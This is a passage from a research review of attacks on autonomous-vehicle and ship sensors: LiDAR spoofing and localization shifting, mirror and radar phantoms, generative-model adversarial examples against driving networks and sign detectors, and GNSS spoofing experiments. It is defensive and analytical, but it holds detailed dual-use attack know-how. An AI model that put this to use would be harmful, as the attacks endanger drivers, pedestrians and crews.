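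This check preserved 73 per cent of the point cloud during a high-frequency attack with a pedestrian 40 metres away. Without the check, none of the point cloud survived. The result is a proof of concept for the principle only. The researchers scanned the scene indoors at two laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, so the chip they built has yet to authenticate pulses in real time. They tested only the original flood, and they note that an attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses would require a different defence.

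If a flood gets through, the resulting points are too corrupted to repair easily. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes them as nearly random noise, so it tries to recover the scene from the sensor's raw waveforms instead. The randomness also makes the attack easy to notice. Sato and colleagues recommend that vehicles check for it and respond cautiously, for example by slowing down, though they consider the right response an open problem.

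Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, used electromagnetic interference instead of light to disturb the electronics of five commercial LiDARs. Depending on the signal and the LiDAR model, they could add points, remove them, or make the unit shut down until someone restarted it. They hid an object from 5 metres away, a much shorter distance than in the laser experiments.

### Shifting the vehicle's own position

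Many vehicles also use LiDAR to work out where they are. The software compares the latest scan with a map or with earlier scans, and looks for the position and orientation that make them fit best:

choose the pose T that minimizes the sum of (distance from T(pᵢ) to its nearest reference point)²

Each pᵢ is a point in the latest scan, and T moves it to where it would lie if the vehicle had that position and orientation. This process, called scan matching, depends on the shape of the surroundings. Next to a long, plain wall, the points fix the vehicle's distance from the wall but not its position along the wall. A single building corner can supply the missing information. If an attacker erases the corner from the scan, the computed position can shift along the wall with hardly any increase in the mismatch.

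In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) scored locations by how much of the geometry useful for localization lies within the angle that one spoofing device can alter. Open areas tend to be vulnerable because their few useful features often lie in the same direction. In simulation, removal attacks left the average position error below half a metre in places with well-spread features, but caused errors of several metres in many of the most vulnerable ones. Operators can use the score to find risky stretches of a route.

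In an outdoor test with a ground vehicle, removal attacks caused errors of 8.4, 6.1 and 4.2 metres in three widely used localization programs, all of which exceed the width of a typical lane. Injection attacks had been stronger in simulation but caused smaller errors in this test, of 4.8, 4.1 and 2.8 metres, probably because the equipment could falsify only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers. All six errors are large enough to matter on a road, where a car touches the lane line after drifting 0.29 metres on a local street or 0.74 metres on a highway.

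The test conditions favoured the attacker. The vehicle relied on LiDAR alone, without inertial sensors or GNSS, and the researchers limited the sensor's range to 50 metres to create more vulnerable spots. They suggested adding inertial sensors as one remedy.

Adding inertial data did not stop the attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026). It succeeded against all three localization programs, two of which combined LiDAR with inertial measurements, even in places full of usable features. The attack injects a false flat wall or corner that repeatedly moves towards or away from the vehicle. Scan-matching software discards pairs of points that are farther apart than a set limit, so a wall that jumped a long way between scans would have no effect. The attack works best when the wall moves by just under that limit each time, much as a slow drift gets past a Kalman filter.

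In simulations on data from a university campus, moving walls caused an error of at least 3 metres in an average of 87.2 per cent of trials, compared with 22.8 per cent for a stationary wall. In an indoor experiment with real lasers, the rate was close to 100 per cent, but each indoor figure came from 100 repeated calculations on recorded data with different random starting conditions, not 100 separate attacks. The sensor was again an older LiDAR with a known scanning pattern, and the researchers expect the attack to be less effective against sensors that use random timing or fingerprints. For vehicles without such sensors, they propose software that ignores the LiDAR position when it disagrees with a separate inertial estimate.

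### Mirrors

A mirror can create a false object without any false light. The LiDAR's pulse hits the mirror, travels on to a real object, and returns by the same route. The sensor assumes that the light went straight out and back, so it computes

measured distance = distance to mirror + distance from mirror to object

If a mirror 5 metres from the LiDAR reflects a van parked 4 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR places a van 9 metres away, behind the mirror, where there may be only road. A mirror can also hide an object by reflecting the LiDAR's pulses elsewhere.

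Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested both false and missing objects with a full-size car running Autoware. As the car approached a turn, mirrors costing about $60 reflected LiDAR pulses onto its own side, creating a phantom in its path. With a small mirror area, the detector labelled the phantom "unknown", but the planner still treated it as an obstacle. With the largest area, the detector identified it as a vehicle with 74 per cent confidence. The self-driving car stopped for the phantom, and the mirror's angle determined whether it stopped before the turn or abruptly in the middle of it.

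The car was travelling at only 8 kilometres an hour, the car park's speed limit. The phantom caused a rear-end collision only in the CARLA simulator, where the car braked from over 25 kilometres an hour and the vehicle behind reacted too late. The evidence for hiding objects is weaker still. A mirror removed a traffic cone from the point cloud at every angle tested, but the car was parked 4 metres from the cone, with the mirror between them.

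Random pulse timing and fingerprints can't reveal a mirror attack, because the mirror reflects the LiDAR's own pulses, which have the correct signature. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a software filter based on geometry and brightness, which removed 96 per cent of the phantom's points from recordings of this attack.

### False echoes in automotive radar

Car radars usually send out a "chirp", a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen further, and the gap between the two frequencies is proportional to the delay. A car 30 metres ahead returns its echo after 200 nanoseconds. If an attacker sends a similar signal that arrives 67 nanoseconds after the real echo, the radar detects a car 40 metres ahead.

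The radar measures speed by comparing echoes from successive chirps. Its waves are about 4 millimetres long. If a car gets 0.1 millimetres closer between chirps, the round trip becomes 0.2 millimetres shorter, and the echo's phase (its position within the wave's cycle) shifts by a twentieth of a cycle. If the chirps are 20 microseconds apart, the car is approaching at 5 metres a second. An attacker can imitate this motion by shifting the phase of the false echo by the same amount from one chirp to the next.

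A convincing phantom needs a false distance and a false speed that agree. If its distance shrinks by 5 metres a second while the phase of its signal indicates that it is stationary, tracking software has reason to reject it. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, built a prototype that falsified distance and speed together, so that the phantom moved as a real vehicle could.

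The attacker also has to match the radar's chirps, and most earlier demonstrations assumed that the attacker knew the chirp settings. MadRadar, a system developed at Duke University, instead estimates the settings in real time, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's seminar abstract *MadRadar* (2026). The mmSpoof device also needs no prior knowledge of the radar, its developers say in UC San Diego's *team develops new attacker device to improve autonomous car safety*.

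The MadRadar researchers tested their attacks on real radars in cars moving at road speeds, according to Duke University's *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate*. They made a non-existent car appear, hid a real one, and made a real car seem to change course. To hide the car, they surrounded its echo with masking signals, according to Live Science's *MadRadar hack can make self-driving cars 'hallucinate' imaginary vehicles*. To change a car's apparent course, they hid its true echo and supplied a false one. One of the researchers also described a hypothetical case in which cruise control speeds up because the car ahead seems to be accelerating.

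Zhang and colleagues note practical limits on radar attacks: the false signal weakens with distance, hiding an object takes a signal strong enough to saturate the receiver, and moving an object's apparent position requires an unbroken sequence of false echoes. The Duke team recommends that carmakers randomize radar settings over time, much as newer LiDARs randomize their pulses. An attacker who has to estimate the settings would then have to keep estimating them throughout the attack, and any lapse would interrupt the sequence of false echoes.

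## Generative models that produce adversarial sensor data

A generative model learns from recordings what sensor data usually looks like, then produces similar samples. An attacker can use one to search for realistic inputs that the target model gets wrong. These inputs need not resemble any particular recording, whereas editing pixels or adding false echoes alters a real scene. The attacker must still get the generated input into the vehicle. Researchers have done this on the road with printed pictures, but the studies of generated LiDAR data described below tested it only on a computer.

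### Realistic inputs that a model gets wrong

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, defined this kind of input. Let o(x) be the label that people would give an image x, and f(x) the label that the model gives it. An unrestricted adversarial example is any realistic image for which

o(x) ≠ f(x)

Conventional adversarial examples must also lie within a small distance ε of a recorded image that the model labels correctly. With that limit, an attacker might put stickers on an existing stop sign. Without it, the attacker could make a new sign with a different font or size, as long as people still recognised it as a stop sign.

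Removing the limit gives the attacker far more images to search. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 999 out of every 1,000 realistic images of stop signs. A million generated images would then include about 1,000 failures, and an attacker with the model's gradients can find some without generating the full million.

Song and colleagues searched with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, most values of z produce a plausible image, and a small change in z changes the image slightly.

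Their GAN also accepted a label, so they could request a handwritten 3 and adjust z until the target model classified the image as another digit. Throughout the search, a separate classifier checked that the image still looked like a 3. They also kept z close to its random starting value, because otherwise the search might have found the same image every time.

The true label of a newly generated image is uncertain, unlike that of a photograph with only a tiny change. Song and colleagues therefore showed each generated image to five people and took the majority's answer as the true label.

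Song and colleagues tested the method against certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that small changes can't alter the model's answer for most images. For one such classifier, the proof showed that attacks changing pixels by up to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) could succeed at most 5.8 per cent of the time. The researchers generated 1,000 images of each digit that this classifier got wrong, and people recognised 88.8 per cent of them as the intended digit. Song and colleagues point out that the proof was still valid, because it covers only small changes to existing images. The 88.8 per cent isn't directly comparable with the certified limit, because it measures how recognisable the generated failures were. For the digit 1, people recognised only 57.3 per cent of the generated images, so the generator itself sometimes failed.

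These experiments used handwritten digits, house numbers and faces. Applying the idea to driving requires a model that can generate whole street scenes.

### How a diffusion model is steered

Many later attacks use diffusion models, which generate a sample by removing noise step by step. To train one, developers mix real samples with random noise:

noisy sample = √a × real sample + √(1 − a) × noise

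As a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, the mixture changes from almost all real sample to almost all noise. At a = 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the real sample plus 0.6 times the noise, so a pixel with a true value of 0.5 and a noise value of 1 has a mixed value of 1.0. A network learns to predict the noise in such mixtures. If it predicts the noise correctly, the software can recover the pixel's true value by calculating (1.0 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5.

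To generate a sample, the software starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes part of it. The predictions are rough at first, so the early steps settle the overall layout and the later ones fill in detail. A user can steer the process by adding a small push to each step, a technique called guidance. Guidance usually makes the sample match a description, but an attacker can use it to produce samples that another model gets wrong.

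Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, applied this to LiDAR. A range image is a point cloud laid out as a flat grid, where each pixel's position gives the direction of a laser pulse and its value gives the measured distance. They targeted a segmentation network, which labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on. They gave a ready-made diffusion model a map showing where each type of object should be, and the model generated a matching scan.

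For the first half of the 50 steps, they left the model alone. A segmentation network trained on clean scans gives unreliable gradients on noisy ones, and the scene first needs a recognisable layout. After each later step, they applied the push

z′ = z + s × g ÷ ‖g‖

Here z is the partly denoised scan in the model's compressed form. The gradient g is the direction of change in z that increases the segmentation network's error fastest. Dividing g by its length, ‖g‖, makes every change the same size, s. The next denoising step moves the scan back towards realistic data, so the final scan is a compromise between looking realistic and causing segmentation errors.

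### Damage and realism in generated LiDAR scans

Bouras and colleagues generated 1,024 scans at each strength, using label maps from SemanticKITTI, a public set of labelled LiDAR recordings from real streets. For every attacked scan, they generated a clean one from the same starting noise and label map, so any difference between the two came from the guidance. They used the gradients of one segmentation network, CENet, and tested whether the attack transferred to another, RangeNet++.

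The score for each class of object is the number of pixels that the true and predicted areas share, divided by the number that lie in either. If a road covers 100 pixels and the network labels 100 pixels as road, 80 of them correctly, the score is 80 ÷ 120, or 67 per cent. The overall score is the average over all classes, and the table shows how far each attack reduced it. Realism is measured as a statistical distance from real scans, so lower is better. FGSM is the fast gradient sign method, and SegPGD is a version of projected gradient descent designed for segmentation. Both made small changes to scans that the diffusion model had already generated.

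| Attack | Drop on CENet (%) | Drop on RangeNet++ (%) | Distance from real scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean generated scans) | – | – | 106.9 |
| Guided diffusion, s = 3 | 25.7 | 18.7 | 98.6 |
| Guided diffusion, s = 6 | 46.8 | 40.1 | 108.6 |
| Guided diffusion, s = 10 | 64.2 | 58.4 | 136.1 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.016 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 109.8 |
| SegPGD, ε = 0.004 | 53.3 | 21.7 | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, ε = 0.016 | 91.6 | 60.0 | 107.8 |

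Stronger guidance reduced both networks' performance more, but the highest setting made the scans clearly less realistic. Starting the guidance earlier had a similar effect. With s = 6 and guidance from a quarter of the way through, the drop on RangeNet++ rose from 40.1 to 51.2 per cent and the distance from real scans rose from 108.6 to 123.2.

Bouras and colleagues emphasise how well their attack transfers between networks. At s = 6, it reduced RangeNet++'s score by almost twice as much as the weakest version of SegPGD, with similar realism. However, the next version of SegPGD did more damage to both networks than guided diffusion at s = 6 or s = 10, and its scans were slightly closer to real ones. A conventional attack with a well-chosen limit was therefore better on these measures. The guided scans do look smoother than those from strong conventional attacks, which have visible speckle.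 Bouras and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that input-cleaning defences (some of them diffusion models) remove small pixel changes more easily, but they didn't test such a defence.

The researchers did not report whether the attack transfers in the opposite direction, from RangeNet++ to CENet. When they used RangeNet++'s gradients to guide the attack, RangeNet++'s own score fell by a similar 46.4 per cent.

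The percentages are also relative to very low starting scores. Both networks were trained on real scans and did worse on generated ones even without an attack, with CENet scoring 9.19 out of 100 and RangeNet++ 18.91. CENet's 46.8 per cent drop was therefore a fall to about 4.9. The scores for common objects are more informative. At s = 6, RangeNet++'s score fell from 68.5 to 31.3 for cars and from 66.2 to 25.0 for road.

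An attacker can also aim for a particular error. In one example, the researchers tried to make the network label road as pavement. It did so for 35.8 per cent of the pixels it had previously labelled as road, gave 13.1 per cent another wrong label, and still labelled the rest as road. The researchers didn't connect either network to driving software, so the effect on a planned path is unknown.

### Point clouds of single objects

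Generated data can also be added to an existing object. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* to mislead models that classify a single object from its point cloud. To disguise a chair, for instance, they gave the diffusion model a compressed description of an object from another class. The model then added points influenced by that description, while a limit on the distance between the original and altered clouds preserved the chair's overall shape.

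This black-box attack succeeded 86 or 87 per cent of the time against three classifiers. The best conventional attack built on a substitute model reached 76 to 78 per cent. The black-box attack still succeeded at least 81 per cent of the time against two simple defences, removing outlying points and deleting 500 points at random. Success rates varied more on a second dataset, from 64 per cent for chairs to 93 per cent for benches, depending on the classifier.

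Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method has "significant time costs", but elsewhere in the paper they say it takes less time than conventional attacks. They give no timings for either claim. A slow method could still work for an attacker who prepares a point cloud in advance, but not for one who has to respond to a moving car.

The objects came from computer-aided design models, with 2,048 points spread evenly over each one in the main dataset. A LiDAR on a road records only the side of an object facing it, and fewer points at greater distances. The paper's conclusion describes a successful attack on an "autopilot system" in varied lighting and vehicle states, but its experiments involved no vehicle, sensor or road scan. They show that the classifiers are vulnerable but don't establish that a car would misidentify an object.

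### Camera frames for end-to-end driving models

A generative model can also make a small change to a real image harder to notice. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) converted a real camera frame back into the noise from which their model would generate it, altered that noise slightly and generated the frame again. Their model used a one-step version of flow matching, a method related to diffusion that learns the direction from noise to data. The attack altered this direction as well as the noise. Because the result stays close to the original frame, it is a conventional adversarial example made with a generative tool.

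The attack targets the transformer inside a driving model. A transformer is a type of network that calculates how strongly each part of its input relates to the others. Zeng and colleagues call their method grey-box and write that the attacker only needs to know that the target contains a transformer. In their main experiments, however, the attacker also had to compute gradients through the target's own transformer, which normally requires a copy of it. If a carmaker built on a published image model, an attacker might be able to use that model as an approximate copy, although further training would change the version in the car.

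The tests used two research models: SimLingo, which combines vision and language, and TransFuser, which combines camera and LiDAR data. On recorded frames, the attack made SimLingo plan an unsafe path 87 per cent of the time in daylight and 86 per cent at night. It made TransFuser do so 88 per cent of the time in ordinary scenes and 69 per cent in complex ones.

The closed-loop test used SimLingo on ten routes in the CARLA simulator, with one in every ten frames altered. The table compares the attack with four others. FGSM and PGD (projected gradient descent) change pixels directly, NCF changes colours, and DiffAttack uses a diffusion model.

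| Attack | Route completed (%) | Off-road rate (%) | Collisions (average) | Runs in which the car got stuck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FGSM | 42.3 | 15.0 | 2.7 | 70 |
| PGD | 23.1 | 16.3 | 2.4 | 70 |
| NCF | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| DiffAttack | 5.1 | 18.6 | 0.6 | 70 |
| Adversarial flow matching | 17.3 | 40.1 | 1.5 | 60 |

Route completion alone is a poor measure of danger, since the colour attack reduced it to zero by making the car stand still. Adversarial flow matching drove the car off the road far more than the other attacks. FGSM and PGD caused more collisions, but they changed the image much more visibly. The unattacked model completed every route, so the failures are easy to attribute to the attacks, but the test covered only ten routes and one model.

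The attack was much weaker when the attacker didn't have the target's gradients. Frames built on SimLingo succeeded against TransFuser 12.8 per cent of the time. Frames built on TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo 46.7 per cent of the time, but all six attacks scored between 45 and 51 per cent in that test, despite using different methods. This suggests SimLingo may have often failed on those images anyway, and the comparison includes no failure rate for unaltered frames to rule this out. The claim that the method comes close to a black-box attack therefore has little support.

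Speed is another obstacle. Each altered frame took about 6.7 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, compared with about 10 seconds for DiffAttack. A simulator can pause while the attacker computes, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 93 metres in 6.7 seconds. Altering one in ten frames from a camera that records 30 frames a second would require three altered frames a second, about 20 times faster than the method can produce them. Zeng and colleagues suggest inserting occasional frames at critical moments, or preparing patterns in advance and printing them. They state that all their evaluations were digital, so they tested neither approach on a real vehicle.

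### From a file to the road

An attacker can get generated data into a driving system through the sensor or by altering the sensor's recorded data. Most studies skip this step. The *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does so explicitly. Its attacks on LiDAR perception move, delete or add points in the detector's digital input and leave the physical scene unchanged.

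Injecting a full generated scan into a LiDAR with lasers would be extremely difficult. Each of Bouras and colleagues' range images has 64 rows and 1,024 columns, or up to 65,536 distances, and Sato and colleagues' best laser injection placed only about a tenth as many points. The attacker would also have to suppress the real echoes wherever they differed from the generated scene. As the car moved, each new scan would have to show the same false scene from a slightly different position, but the diffusion attack generates one scan at a time. Adding points to a single object, as Zhao and colleagues did, is closer to what lasers can do, but they didn't test whether a laser could place those points accurately enough.

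Malware between the sensor and the neural network avoids all these optical problems. But an attacker with that much access has simpler options, such as deleting a pedestrian from the scan or replaying an old recording. A generative model would be most useful if the vehicle checked its data for signs of tampering, because realistic data is harder to reject. Hiding the changes from people matters less, since normally nobody looks at the frames between the camera and the network. Forged ship tracks are easier to deliver than forged camera frames or scans, because ships already accept position reports by radio.

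Cameras are the easiest sensors to reach with generated data, because an attacker can print an image and leave it beside the road. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* with DiffSign, which uses a text-to-image diffusion model to produce pictures that resemble street art or advertising. DiffSign uses a sign detector's errors to guide the generation until the detector classifies the picture as a particular traffic sign. These pictures are also unrestricted adversarial examples, but people are meant to see no sign in them at all.

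The researchers printed the pictures as posters and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, with a camera configured like those in Baidu's Apollo system. The detector reported the false sign in 83.3 per cent of frames overall. False speed-limit signs worked at least 96 per cent of the time in sun, cloud and darkness, but the rate for false stop signs fell from 85.4 per cent in sunshine to 47.8 per cent at night.

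They then drove two production cars from different brands past the posters, ten times for each combination of sign and position. The cars' displays showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign in 97 per cent of runs. This was a black-box test, because the researchers had built the pictures using a public detector. Wang and colleagues had mostly failed to hide signs from commercial cars. The cars and methods differed, but the two results fit the general pattern that faking an object is easier than hiding one.

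The car tests recorded what the display showed, but not whether the car braked. A separate simulation tested braking, and the attack triggered an emergency stop in every run. The posters were not completely inconspicuous. In a survey of 121 people, just 41 per cent thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life, although only 21 per cent thought the pictures contained a real traffic sign.

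### Generating rare scenes for testing

Developers of self-driving cars use the same kinds of model to test their systems. A world model generates sensor data that responds to the vehicle's actions, so engineers can simulate situations too rare or dangerous to record. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a diffusion-based world model that generates consistent video across several camera views of British, American and German streets. Waymo (2026) announced a model that produces matching camera and LiDAR data for events such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant on the road. It can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would record. Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation of the model, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*.

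Matching data from several sensors would also help an attacker, because a false LiDAR scan is easier to detect when the camera shows a different scene. None of the attacks above generates both LiDAR and camera data.

Engineers can also search for scenes that a driving system handles badly, much as an attacker would. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used one diffusion model to propose paths for another car, such as a sudden cut-in, and selected those that came close to the self-driving car without hitting it. A second diffusion model turned the resulting scenes into video from six cameras. The researchers discarded any scene in which the self-driving car would have crashed on its originally recorded path, so every remaining test had at least one safe path.

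In generated videos with an aggressive car, average collision rates for four end-to-end driving models were about 10 to 27 times as high as in the original recordings. For one of them, VAD, the rate rose from 0.26 to 7.05 per cent. Flaws in the generated images could also have confused the models, so Xu and colleagues regenerated the ordinary scenes without the aggressive car. VAD's collision rate on those was only 0.37 per cent, so most of the increase came from the aggressive car's behaviour.

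## How counterfeit satellite signals shift a computed position

A GNSS receiver measures distance by timing signals, as a LiDAR does, but it transmits nothing itself. Each satellite continuously broadcasts a repeating code, its orbit and the time. The receiver notes when the code arrives, subtracts the time it left the satellite, and multiplies the difference by the speed of light. An attacker who can make a receiver accept false signals controls those arrival times and therefore the measured distances.

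### Four distances and one clock

Engineers call each measured distance a pseudorange, because it includes errors as well as the true distance:

pseudorange = true distance + clock error + noise

The clock error is how far off the receiver's clock is, converted to metres. If the clock is one microsecond fast, every satellite seems about 300 metres too far away. The noise includes leftover errors in the satellites' orbits and in the corrections for atmospheric delay. Penn State's *The Pseudorange Equation* lists these as separate terms.

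The receiver must solve for four unknowns: its three position coordinates and its clock error. Each satellite supplies one equation, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Because it calculates its clock error along with its position, an ordinary quartz clock is good enough, as Penn State's *The Navigation Solution* points out.

A simplified case shows what false delays do. Suppose a ship can only move east or west, with one satellite far away to the east and another equally far to the west. There are now two unknowns, so two satellites are enough. Subtracting one pseudorange from the other cancels the clock error:

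distance east of the midpoint = (western pseudorange − eastern pseudorange) ÷ 2

Each false delay of 100 nanoseconds adds about 30 metres to a pseudorange.

| Western signal | Eastern signal | Change in position | Change in clock error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ns late | 100 ns late | none | 100 ns |
| 100 ns late | unchanged | 15 m east | 50 ns |
| 100 ns late | 100 ns early | 30 m east | none |

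Unequal delays on the satellite signals shift the computed position, whereas an equal delay on all of them changes only the receiver's computed time. The same holds in three dimensions with real satellites. To fake a movement, the attacker changes each pseudorange by as much as the distance to that satellite would have changed if the ship had really moved.

A receiver using exactly four satellites has no spare equation for checking its answer, but with eight it can test whether all the pseudoranges agree on one position. An attacker who captures only some of the signals usually makes the pseudoranges disagree. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) describes the outcome as hard to predict, since the receiver may compute the false position the attacker chose, some other wrong position, or none. If the attacker replaces every signal consistently, the pseudoranges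 agree and the check does not detect the attack.

### Why civilian signals are easy to imitate

A GPS satellite transmits at about 50 watts from an altitude of some 20,000 kilometres, according to *Position, Navigation, and Timing Weaponization in the Maritime Domain* (Zorri and Kessler, 2024). By the time the signal reaches the ground, it is weaker than the background noise in the receiver. The receiver finds it by sliding a copy of the signal's code along the incoming noise until the two line up. The many small matches then add up, while the noise mostly cancels. A transmitter on the ground is thousands of times closer than the satellites, so it can easily produce a stronger match.

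The attacker can also copy the code. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, by Bhatti and Humphreys, explains that military GPS signals are unpredictable by design, but civilian signals are unencrypted, follow published specifications, and carry data that is easy to predict. Most civilian signals also carry no authentication, although some newer services have begun to add it. A receiver without authentication can judge a signal only by its properties, such as its strength and timing.

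### Jamming the receiver first

An attacker can capture a receiver by jamming it until it loses the true satellite signals. The receiver then searches for any signal with the right code, and a false signal that is stronger than the jamming is the easiest to find. Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, told Yachting Monthly in 2026 that the vast majority of current receivers accept whatever signal they find during this search, even if it puts the vessel in a completely different place and time.

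The crew sees the position disappear and then return somewhere else. Navigation software gets a gap followed by a large residual, which should be a clear warning, but a Kalman filter's prediction becomes less certain during the gap, so the filter may accept a jump it would have rejected before the gap.

Argo and colleagues review two smartphone studies by one team, which suggest that jamming helps the attacker. In the first, three phones often tracked the false signals but left them out of the position calculation. In the second, the team tested 18 phones, jammed them before sending the false signals, and reduced the false displacement from 144 to 12 kilometres. These phones were much more likely to report the false position. Because the team also changed the number of phones and the displacement, it is unclear how much of the difference came from the jamming.

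### Gradually overpowering the true signals

An attacker can also take over a receiver without interrupting the signal. The false signals start aligned with the true ones at the victim's antenna, then slowly become stronger. The receiver keeps adjusting its copy of the code to maintain the best match, so it eventually follows the false signals. Once it does, the attacker begins to change the timing of the false signals. This is harder than jamming first, because the attacker has to know where the antenna is and track the true signals there.

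The crew sees a steady position with no alarm. If the false position drifts by half a metre per second, the delays in the two-satellite example change by less than 2 nanoseconds per second. A drift this slow can keep the residuals small.

Some equipment accepts much cruder changes. Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, tested commercial radio units that cars use to report their position and speed to roadside equipment. They describe their attack as a gradual takeover, but the car's reported speed changed abruptly when the false signals took effect. The reports implied accelerations of almost 20 metres per second squared, more than an ordinary car can achieve. In one test, the reports showed a car travelling through Madrid at 200 kilometres an hour. The roadside unit accepted the reports without detecting the attack. A simple limit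 on plausible acceleration would have caught them. The researchers mention possible false collision alerts and disrupted traffic, but they tested only the reports.

### The White Rose of Drachs

In June 2013, a team from the University of Texas at Austin tested gradual capture on a 65-metre yacht, the White Rose of Drachs. The crew had invited them aboard for a voyage from Monaco to Rhodes, and the test took place in international waters about 30 miles off Italy. From the upper deck, the researchers broadcast false GPS signals towards the yacht's two GPS antennas. A separate antenna received the true signals, so they knew the yacht's real position.

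The attack was designed to look like an ocean current. Suppose the false signals make a yacht appear to drift left of its planned line. The captain steers right to correct the drift, and the display shows the yacht returning to the line. The yacht was actually on the line to begin with and is now moving off to the right.

Bhatti and Humphreys divided the attack into three stages. In the first, they made the false position drift sideways at 0.5 metres a second until the yacht was 200 metres off its line. They then raised the rate to 2 metres a second until the yacht was 700 metres off, when they stopped the drift and left it on a parallel track. Throughout, the captain kept the displayed position within 200 metres of the planned line. At the yacht's speed of about 15 knots, a sideways drift of 0.5 metres a second requires a course change of less than 4 degrees. According to UT Austin's account,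 no alarm sounded. The people on board could feel the yacht turn and see the curve in its wake, but the electronic chart showed a straight line.

The researchers later ran the recorded data through a detector they had designed. It used a Kalman filter to predict the yacht's position from its heading and speed, and tested the residual every 250 seconds. At 0.5 metres a second, the yacht takes less than seven minutes to move 200 metres, which allows only one or two tests. The detector missed this first stage. In four of five runs, which differed only in the timing of the tests, it caught the faster second stage before the yacht was 700 metres off course.

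The yacht's speed log, which measures speed through the water, was broken, so the detector had to assume a constant speed. A working log might have helped, but Bhatti and Humphreys doubt that any detector relying on a ship's standard navigation sensors could reliably catch such a slow attack in time. A real current has the same effect on those instruments as the attack, so the detector has to tolerate ordinary currents to avoid constant false alarms.

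The experiment shows that false signals can steer a real ship through its crew's own corrections. The captain had agreed to the test, so it does not show how an unsuspecting crew would react. The transmitter was also on board, a short distance from its target. An attacker on another vessel would have to estimate the ship's position remotely, though Bhatti and Humphreys note that ships routinely do this with radar.

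Radar can also warn the crew about other ships without relying on GNSS, but it can't detect underwater hazards. Many crews don't trust a comparison between radar echoes and the charted coastline, because the two often line up poorly even in normal conditions. A second GPS receiver doesn't help if it receives the same false signals.

In 1995, the GPS receiver on the cruise liner Royal Majesty lost its antenna connection soon after the ship left Bermuda, and it switched to estimating position from heading and speed. The crew didn't notice and kept trusting the display, even when a buoy they expected was missing. The ship was 31 kilometres off course when it ran aground near Nantucket. Manufacturers have since made the loss of GPS more obvious on the bridge, but a successful spoofing attack causes no apparent loss of signal.

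### Leading a driver to the wrong destination

A ship in open water can turn almost anywhere, but a car has to stay on the road, so its driver will notice if a false position makes the navigation app announce a left turn where there is none. In *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us* (2018), Zeng, Liu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could avoid this by choosing a false position from which the app's route has the same sequence of turns as a route on the roads where the car actually is. The driver then follows instructions that fit the road but lead to the wrong place.

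The researchers first simulated the attack on 600 recorded taxi trips in Manhattan and Boston. They found an average of 1,547 possible false routes per trip. For 599 of the trips, at least one route would have sent the car the wrong way along a road. These routes are possible on the street maps, but a driver might still refuse to turn into oncoming traffic.

Two of the researchers then tried the attack in their own car, late at night in a Chinese suburb and with official permission. One drove, following Google Maps exactly, while the other broadcast the false signals from the back seat. On two routes, the car ended up 2.1 and 2.5 kilometres from its intended destination. In separate tests with parked cars, the attack worked from up to 40 or 50 metres away and took roughly 35 to 60 seconds to make a phone lock onto the false signals. An attacker outside the car would therefore have to follow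 it closely.

To find out whether other people would notice, the team recruited 40 participants, half in the United States and half in China, and told them the study was a test of driving software. The participants drove through a simulated Budapest using a real navigation app, which received false positions directly from a server. The false route included a highway, whereas the correct one used only local roads. Each participant could make the trip up to four times, in different light and weather.

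Two of the 40 participants recognised the attack. Both noticed that the app showed a local road while they were on a highway, and one also checked the street names. The other 38 reached the wrong destination every time. Almost all participants noticed that the GPS signal disappeared for about 30 seconds at the start, but they kept driving. In interviews afterwards, 95 per cent said they had experienced GPS faults before. People who are used to such faults may therefore pay little attention to the signal loss that a crude takeover causes.

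Participants controlled the simulated car with a keyboard and mouse, and one said they could drive more recklessly than on a real road. The team tested only one route, in a city it chose because participants would not know it. The results are most relevant to drivers who depend on a navigation app. A self-driving car has no passenger checking street names, but an attacker may have to falsify more data because the car combines readings from several sensors.

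There is less evidence from autonomous vehicles. *Multimodal In-Vehicle Sensor Fusion for Cyber-Secured Autonomous Navigation* (Rahman, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) used data from drives on a university campus to model a slow drift that continued through turns. The study compared true pseudoranges with emulated false ones, so it tested the arithmetic of the attack more than whether an attacker could capture a receiver.

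### One target or a whole region

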